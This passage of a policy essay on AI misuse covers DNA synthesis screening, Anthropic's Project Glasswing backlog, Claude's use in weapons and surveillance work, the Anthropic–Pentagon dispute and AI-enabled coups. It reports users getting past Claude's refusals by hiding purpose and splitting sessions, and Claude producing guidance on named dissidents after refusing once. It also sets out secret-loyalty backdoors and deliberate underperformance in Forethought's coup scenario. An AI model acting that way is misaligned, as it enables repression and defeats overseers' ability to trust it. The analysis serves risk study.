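Congress could extend screening to every buyer. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter supporting this (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Both chambers have bipartisan bills. The House bill went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), and NTI hopes a combined version will pass early in the next Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

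### How well screening works

Tests of screening have produced mixed results. In an experiment that Esvelt and his colleagues reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening was voluntary and the companies may have trusted the customer, but the result suggests that a determined buyer had little trouble finding a supplier.

Screening software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but an AI protein design model can change a sequence substantially while trying to preserve the protein's function. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft tested this on computers and found that existing screening programs missed many redesigned toxins. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work, though new design tools will require further updates. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*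 describes an experimental addition from Google DeepMind, a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins that would let a DNA supplier recognise their origin. A watermark can help only if the maker of the design tool includes it, so it offers little protection against someone using an older or modified tool.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even at 90 percent, someone who tried seven suppliers at random would have about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9^7) of finding at least one that missed the order, though on average about six would catch it. Screening therefore works much better if suppliers report the orders they refuse, because otherwise the buyer can just try the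 next company. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weakest.

### From materials to vaccines

Someone who can't buy DNA might try to steal a pathogen or collect one from nature. American laboratories must register with the government before holding certain dangerous organisms and toxins, and many countries restrict exports of these and of some production equipment. Such controls work best on things that few people need, and are less useful for ordinary laboratory supplies, which thousands of schools and companies buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) identifies synthesis and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making a harmful agent from scratch, but finds that enforcement isn't keeping up as the work becomes easier.

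If an attacker releases a contagious disease, much depends on how soon anyone notices. In an outbreak that doubles every four days, responding three weeks earlier means starting with about one-thirty-eighth as many infections. Doctors may mistake the first cases for a familiar illness, so some researchers favour sequencing genetic material from sewage or travellers' samples, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the present American system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. Monitoring can also help investigators trace an attack to its source. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a deterrent, though it would deter a state far more than a doomsday sect.

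Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitting respirator filters out particles that carry an airborne virus, whether the virus is natural or engineered. Even imperfect equipment helps. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If respirators prevent half of those infections, the outbreak still grows, because each person infects 1.5 others. If better ventilation and isolation then prevent half of the rest, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. The people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies would need respirators within days, so somebody has to buy and store them in advance.

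Vaccines can end an epidemic, but they usually arrive late. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination programmes began that December. That was exceptionally fast, but the disease had already killed well over a million people. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would shorten the wait, as would vaccines prepared in advance for whole families of viruses. An attacker could try to design a pathogen that escapes an existing vaccine, which is a reason to invest in the ability to make new ones as well as in stockpiles. Gronvall considers screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparation.

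### Early access for defenders

Cyber defenders can start fixing flaws before an attack if they get a powerful model first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic was trying to use the adaptation buffer, the period before attackers have similar models. About 50 partners took part at first and soon found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic chose partners whose software many other organisations rely on, because one repair there can protect many people.

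Anthropic expanded the project in June and merged it in October with its programme for verified security workers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, including parts that large companies depend on. Only this open-source work leaves a public record. Outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

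### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

The public record shows a growing backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger as of 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people responsible for the software, but were not marked as fixed.

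Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws. It counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only the ledger entries marked "fixed". The higher figure is probably the better measure of how many fixes exist, so about 400 of the 4,866 already have one. Even by that count, only about one reported flaw in eight has a fix.

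Openwall (2026) preserves Anthropic's count from 22 May, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. In just over five months, the fixed share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a fix tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. During that time, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The actual workload is smaller, because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that maintainers reasonably decide not to fix. Many of the reports were also only weeks old.

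AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than the steps that follow. Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and explain it to the maintainer, who then has to write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. Of the 37,966 suspected flaws in Anthropic's November count, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company is short of people to check the findings. The service lets maintainers request scans of their own projects, and some have asked for unchecked reports.

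This moves the checking to people who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Nine still awaited a decision. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones. Delay also wastes effort, since other people may find and fix the same flaw in the meantime. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November.

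In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial solution, its ledger includes a code for each flaw, computed from the details. The code does not reveal the details, but it lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed its account.

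VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders found most of them in time, or that most were never very useful to attackers. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, but its basic counts match Anthropic's ledger.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

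Glasswing's backlog could be an argument for restricting powerful models until defenders catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they prefer resilience, which Bernardi and colleagues define as society's capacity to adapt. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

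They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree and judge it by three criteria:

- The intervention is precautionary, restricting people because of expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customers might misuse its product.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

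The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention and chip export controls a modest one. The sudden order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would rank much higher, since it met the first two and arguably the third.

DNA screening, which they recommend, also does poorly on this test. It is precautionary, it burdens suppliers and honest customers, and the new American rules came from the executive branch. The criteria alone therefore don't separate resilience from extraordinary intervention. The better argument for screening is that it costs little, leaves most research unaffected and targets a physical product that an attacker may need.

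Their main historical precedent is encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent fits hacking tools fairly well, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that free programs have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders gained a great deal from them. The precedent fits biology less well, because giving more people instructions for making a pathogen doesn't protect anyone from the disease, whereas encryption directly protected its users.

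They also argue that restrictions on AI depend on a single chokepoint. If one discovery made dangerous models much cheaper to train, a society that had relied on their scarcity would have few other defences. Like Toner, they expect restrictions either to fail or to become steadily more intrusive. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations, so one failure matters less.

Resilience requires many organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it, and call the policy response so far underwhelming. They blame the American government's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating its agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting partly because the president can do it alone. Their explanation is awkward for their case, since a government that can't manage ordinary policy may not deliver resilience either. They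 answer that neglecting resilience now will lead to harsher and less effective restrictions later.

### Where resilience may fall short

Societies usually become more resilient by learning from failures they survive. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and programmers responded with safer software and better patching. Learning this way is unacceptable if the first failure could kill millions of people. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is excellent against credit-card fraud but may be inadequate against engineered pandemics. Remedies such as early detection and respirators still matter, because they could contain a released virus before it causes a pandemic. They would be least reliable against a disease that spreads widely before anyone falls ill. For such threats, even a short delay in access to the relevant capability could justify considerable sacrifices.

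AI may also advance faster than institutions can adapt. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that some harm may become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. They note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood. DNA screening has been slow too. The American policy will take full effect 25 years after the synthesis of poliovirus, and the White House missed its own deadline for issuing it by 15 months. By comparison, open-weight models have recently taken only months to catch up with the best closed models at hacking. AI can speed up some defensive work, such as drafting patches or designing vaccines, but not legislative votes.

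Organisations that are slow to install patches will stay exposed even if maintainers clear the backlog. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and want them to get the expert testing that technology companies already receive. Until these organisations can patch faster, they may gain more from preparing to work without their computers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting a power grid. A water company can train staff to run the pumps by hand and keep spare parts for the machines that would take longest to replace.

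## States that use AI for weapons and war

States can attack in ways that few terrorists can. A water company that can run its pumps by hand may keep operating during a cyberattack, but manual controls won't help if a missile hits the pumping station. Some states already have enough nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe without AI.

Unlike terrorists, states have their own laboratories and test ranges, and they can keep paying for a project through years of failure. They also have lawful authority, so an engineer who designs missiles for a government is usually doing a legal job. Many citizens want their country to have those missiles.

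Closing accounts does little to stop a government that can train its own models or requisition existing ones. Other countries restrain it mainly through *deterrence*, the threat of a response so damaging that an attack isn't worth making. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* counts both intentions and capabilities as part of a threat. Deterrence acts on a government's intentions rather than limiting its capabilities, as access controls do.

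### Rockets, drones and targeting software

In September 2026 Anthropic described six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in northern Yemen was working on three weapons, including a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of the software engineers who would normally write the guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding their purpose and dividing the work between sessions. The group fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a weapon ready for use. The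 bans ended the group's access to Claude, but by then it had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

In Russia, a small team of apparent freelancers set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. Each drone would carry an AI model that could choose targets, including people, and trigger a detonation without human approval. The team trained the recognition software on footage of the fighting in Ukraine and used a point in the Donetsk region as its practice target. It tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that Russia's Ministry of Defence funded it. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work.

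The Chinese case has the clearest connection to a state. A researcher linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigned aircraft to jam them over several days. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic reported no failure like the one in Yemen, but it could not tell how well the software would work in a war. Software of this kind depends on accurate information about the enemy's radars.

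In all the weapons development cases, the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Claude did the work of programmers, reviewers and planning staff. In another Chinese case, it helped write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, then played a hostile expert to help the user improve the next draft. Claude probably saved the users a great deal of time, but these cases, like the cyberattacks Anthropic reported, don't measure how much AI increased the users' capabilities.

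These cases are also probably unrepresentative, because a government with a secret weapons programme has good reason to keep it off an American company's computers. The Chinese researcher was already running a second model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see it or switch it off.

### Why one analysis ranks war first

None of these weapons would cause a catastrophe alone. A war between major powers could, and Samuel Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers war the greatest danger from human use of AI. Martin wrote the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. It concerns existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and it leaves aside AI systems that turn against their operators. The scenarios it assesses fall into three categories:

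- *War*: AI makes a major war more likely or more destructive.
- *Totalitarianism*: AI helps one group gain lasting control over most of humanity.
- *Decay*: AI makes civilisation more fragile, for example by spreading cheap and powerful weapons or by making essential services depend on systems that can fail together.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* gives two reasons for ranking war first. New technologies have often caused destruction through war, so this kind of disaster is familiar. Several of the relevant weapons, particularly biological weapons and autonomous cyberweapons, also seem feasible soon.

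Martin scored each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity. A war between the United States and China, fought with weapons worse than nuclear ones, scored 4 for plausibility and 9 for severity. A nuclear war between NATO and Russia that begins with a false alarm scored 5 and 7, and a future in which automation leaves most people poor and powerless scored 6 and 4. Martin says these scores reflect initial intuition, not rigorous analysis. The expert survey that prompted the report is also weak support, since its respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

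### From a new weapon to a catastrophe

The most useful part of the report may be its list of what has to happen before an AI-assisted weapon destroys civilisation:

1. AI becomes capable of contributing to the weapon.
2. Somebody wants the weapon and has the means to build it.
3. A war starts.
4. The war escalates into total war.
5. The total war ends civilisation.

AI could make the last step more likely by helping to invent new weapons of mass destruction. One of Martin's examples is a pure fusion bomb, which would need no enriched uranium or plutonium. Nuclear arms control depends largely on restricting those materials, so inspectors would have much less to monitor. Faster development of biological weapons could also make leaders more confident that they could evade a treaty.

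The weapons that seem feasible soonest support the ranking less than they first appear to. Martin accepts that a contagious disease has little military use, since it could kill the attacker's own people. The Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme anyway, but the danger from such weapons seems at least as great from terrorists as from states. Cyberweapons are more useful to states, but Martin doubts that they could do more damage than a nuclear war. They may also become less effective. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that cybersecurity probably favours defence, because cheap programming lets companies fix flaws without giving up new features.

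More exotic weapons face obstacles at the second step, because somebody has to build and test them. The Yemeni group's failed launch is a small example of how physical tests can delay a project even when software is easy to produce. Martin expects fully automated factories to weaken this barrier eventually, but treats advanced nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and weapons in orbit as long-term risks.

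Existing weapons offer a shorter path to catastrophe, because nuclear powers completed the first two steps decades ago. Martin thinks a nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, but it could easily kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. AI would only have to make such a war more likely or harder to stop.

### How AI could weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. AI could undermine this belief by helping an attacker find and hit those weapons, or by improving missile defences.

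Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average 20 survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is practically zero. If AI raises the attacker's success rate to 99 percent, the average falls to two, and the chance of destroying them all rises to 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If missile defences then have a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that no missile gets through is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent.

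Few leaders would accept even an 18 percent chance of losing a city. But the other country can do the same calculation, and in a crisis it might launch its missiles before it loses them. Even if neither side has this technology, the danger may arise if one suspects that the other has made a secret breakthrough.

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. During the Cold War, human judgement stopped several false alarms from becoming nuclear exchanges. If automated systems detect threats and recommend responses within seconds, leaders may have the final decision only in theory. An AI-assisted cyberattack could add to the confusion if its victim blamed the wrong country. The race to build advanced AI might also start a war, if a government wanted to seize Taiwan's chip factories or believed that a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

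There are good counterarguments. Political leaders have strong reasons to insist on making nuclear decisions themselves, and any country can build defences against its rivals' new weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk also found that automated command systems might reduce the danger in some cases by making decisions more precise and better considered. For example, a system that recognised a false alarm sooner would give leaders more time.

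The balance of these effects will depend on which tasks armed forces automate, and history is little help in estimating it. Martin cites a very rough estimate of 1 percent for the background risk of extinction from major war, based on the death tolls of past wars. The case for ranking war first therefore depends more on the enormous damage it could do than on good evidence that AI will make it likely.

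### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Martin recommended restricting military access to the most advanced models, especially for work close to decision-making. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two much narrower limits and lost its place as a supplier to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records the company's position that Claude was not yet safe for either use.

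The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it said it did not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes. The argument was therefore largely about who had the right to decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department gave the government's view that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

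Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept his department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a product from its systems.

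The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes orders for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and for defence contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have stopped buying Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that the supply-risk label Anthropic sought to block typically applies to companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries.

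Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked the wider ban but left the Department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

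On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. The Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

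### Who limits a government

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander can't safely plan around software that might refuse an order in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, warns of the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. There is also a democratic objection to supplier control, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

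"All lawful purposes" is a weak limit on a government that interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and courts may intervene late or not at all. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its petition, Anthropic complains that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

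The legal dispute stems from a disagreement about the alignment target. Anthropic wanted Claude to serve the military within the company's rules, while the Department wanted a tool that served its operator within the law. If governments punish suppliers whose models might refuse, the remaining suppliers will have a strong reason to build more obedient models. A company can still decline to sell, but this protects people only if its rivals also decline and the government has no adequate model of its own.

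Legislation would be a firmer basis for both of Anthropic's limits, because it would bind the Department whichever model it used and would come from elected representatives, but it would not bind other countries. Martin suggests international agreements on AI-driven warfare, like those on chemical and biological weapons. These would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check whether the software inside requires a person's permission. Rival powers share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but they have much less reason to protect one another's citizens from surveillance by their own governments.

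## Using AI to seize political power

A government that turns its weapons or surveillance on its own citizens has always needed some of them to help. Soldiers must control the streets, officials must sign arrest orders, and engineers must keep the power and telephones working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. An AI system that does whatever its operator asks could do their jobs without resisting in any of these ways.

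### Why plotters need other people

Coups come in two main kinds. In a *military coup*, officers use troops to replace the government. In an *executive coup*, a head of state who took office legally removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, until nobody can stop them. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought gives Venezuela as the best example of a completed executive coup (AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview).

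The success of a military coup depends more on what soldiers expect one another to do than on firepower. Davidson takes this idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own side, so in a crisis most of them support whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that senior generals back them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, people start to believe it, and it becomes true. Some plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way, even if most of the other soldiers privately preferred the old government.

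Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Plotters also risk exposure each time they recruit someone. Suppose each accomplice has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about 12 percent (0.9^20) with 20 accomplices and 81 percent with two. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need people to keep the country running. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

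The law gives people reasons to refuse some orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and officials who break the law can be prosecuted. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that these restraints would not work on an "AI henchman", their term for an AI agent that is loyal to its boss and breaks the law whenever that serves the boss's interests. A good henchman would avoid crimes likely to get its boss caught, but it can't go to prison and has no reason to give evidence against its boss in exchange for a lighter sentence.

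### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of how AI could help a small group take over a country. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. The report identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

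People might build AI that is openly loyal to a leader even if no one is planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

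Someone could also use AI to seize power by giving a model a *secret loyalty*. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as a case where somebody has intentionally made a model advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed it. A simple version takes one fixed action when it meets a trigger, such as a code word. The most flexible version would judge for itself when and how to help that actor. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have AI systems do the work without any employee noticing. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a foreign state could also hack the developer or recruit one of its staff, while terrorists would probably have to rely on planting material in public datasets.

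A few people could have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs might leave only one or two companies at the frontier, or a government might merge the leading companies into a national project. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project could also pull far ahead of its rivals. Its managers might withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public, and then from most staff, while the chief executive kept full access.

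One of these dangers can lead to another. A chief executive with an openly loyal AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models could then deliberately perform badly for everyone else, giving the chief executive exclusive access to their real abilities.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought combines all three in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development into a single organisation, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. After the project builds a self-improving AI system, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

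Reeves orders each generation of AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next. Outside testers find nothing because the project is far ahead of anyone who might check its work. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that all carry this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot call them off, and he declares himself head of state.

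People could have stopped Reeves while he was still replacing his staff with AI. By the time he gives an order that anyone would recognise as a coup, he no longer needs people to carry it out.

Much of what this scenario needs does not exist yet. Reeves needs AI that can do all of AI research, but AI companies still employ human researchers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* predicts that hidden loyalties will become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Reeves also needs a flexible loyalty that survives testing and passes from one model to the next, and researchers have published only much cruder versions. Armies would also need many machines that can fight without human soldiers. The Russian drone swarm in Anthropic's weapons cases had flown only in simulation.

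The AI adviser must also be an excellent political strategist. Davidson expects this skill to come later than programming or mathematics, because developers can't quickly check whether a political plan works. Prometheus also has no close competitors, whereas today even open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Several of these gaps could close at about the same time if AI takes over AI research.

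In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a simpler route, in which a president with a robot army argues that an army should obey its commander-in-chief. This requires no secret loyalty or brilliant strategist. The president could present it as normal practice, because military AI has so far followed instructions and left legal questions to its human operators. Davidson thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid robots that obey the president this way. This route seems more plausible than Reeves's because it has fewer technical steps and needs no concealment, but acting openly also gives opponents time to object.

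### Surveillance as a way to keep power

A new ruler has to stop opponents from organising. If people support whoever they expect to win, an unpopular regime can survive as long as its opponents are afraid to tell one another what they think. Surveillance gives them good reason to be afraid. It used to require a large staff to listen to calls and read messages.

AI is already reducing that staff. In its September 2026 review of misuse, Anthropic described how a customer, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of the platform's records, but at the customer's request, the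 part that writes a dossier on any phone number skips the court-order check by default. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not stop the platform, which runs on local computers with a different model.

In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies logged their findings in the same case-management system, Arman. Each person's file included their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with an "action" tab. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The other unit had Claude build a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected the identities of social media users.

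The Chinese cases show most clearly how AI saves labour. One operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and people connected with Falun Gong. Each file had a section for leverage that officials could use against the person. A local state security bureau automated daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It wrote up the method as a manual for its staff.

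Claude refused inconsistently. It declined to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. When the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. With the Iranian units, it refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of the tools that made profiling possible.

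These governments already spied on their critics, and Anthropic's account doesn't cover what happened to the people in the files, so the cases don't measure how much AI strengthened anyone's hold on power. But they show states replacing analysts and programmers with AI long before they could replace their soldiers.

### Rivals, delays and protest

Courts, opposition parties and competing companies may also have good AI systems, which could help them stop someone from taking over a country. Davidson accepts that a coup would still be hard if everyone had equal access. But good AI is of limited use to people who don't control the machines it runs on. For example, once the armed forces' robots run software loyal to the president, the opposition can't install its own on them. Rival groups restrain a ruler only while they keep some weapons, money or legal powers of their own.

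Armed forces may also adopt AI too slowly to help a plotter. They already worry about foreign spies tampering with their equipment, and would look for similar tampering by a supplier. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different systems, and thinks it might be very hard to make them all obey one hidden master. Forethought replies that a threat of war could rush deployment, and that plotters have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. This reply is convincing if most other soldiers are unsure what their colleagues will do, but much weaker if they know that nearly all their colleagues oppose the coup.

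Ordinary people can resist by striking or refusing to cooperate, as happened in Ghana. Forethought argues that a ruler with enough AI workers could replace the strikers. But that would require automating physical work as well as office work, so strikes should still work long after AI can write propaganda or break into a network.

A plotter inside an AI company also has reason to hesitate because an AI trained to hide its loyalties might be hiding some from the plotter too. A human coup could then turn into an AI takeover. Davidson replies that the company might have private tests that the AI hasn't learned to pass, or might judge the risk to be small. But he adds that plotters could also be deterred by the risk that someone keeps a copy of the secretly loyal model and a test invented years later exposes the plot.

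Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent when asked, but called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent. He then wondered whether to add the risk from company leaders to the risk from presidents. The estimate reflects how seriously he takes the danger but is not evidence for it. His comparison with terrorism is more persuasive. Very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them will be running AI companies and governments.

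### AI that refuses illegal orders

If loyal AI removes the safeguard of humans refusing illegal orders, developers could try to build a similar safeguard into the AI. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents should serve their operators only within the law, especially when they work for a government. In one of its fictional examples, a president who is losing an election orders military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following agent would refuse the order, as a human officer should.

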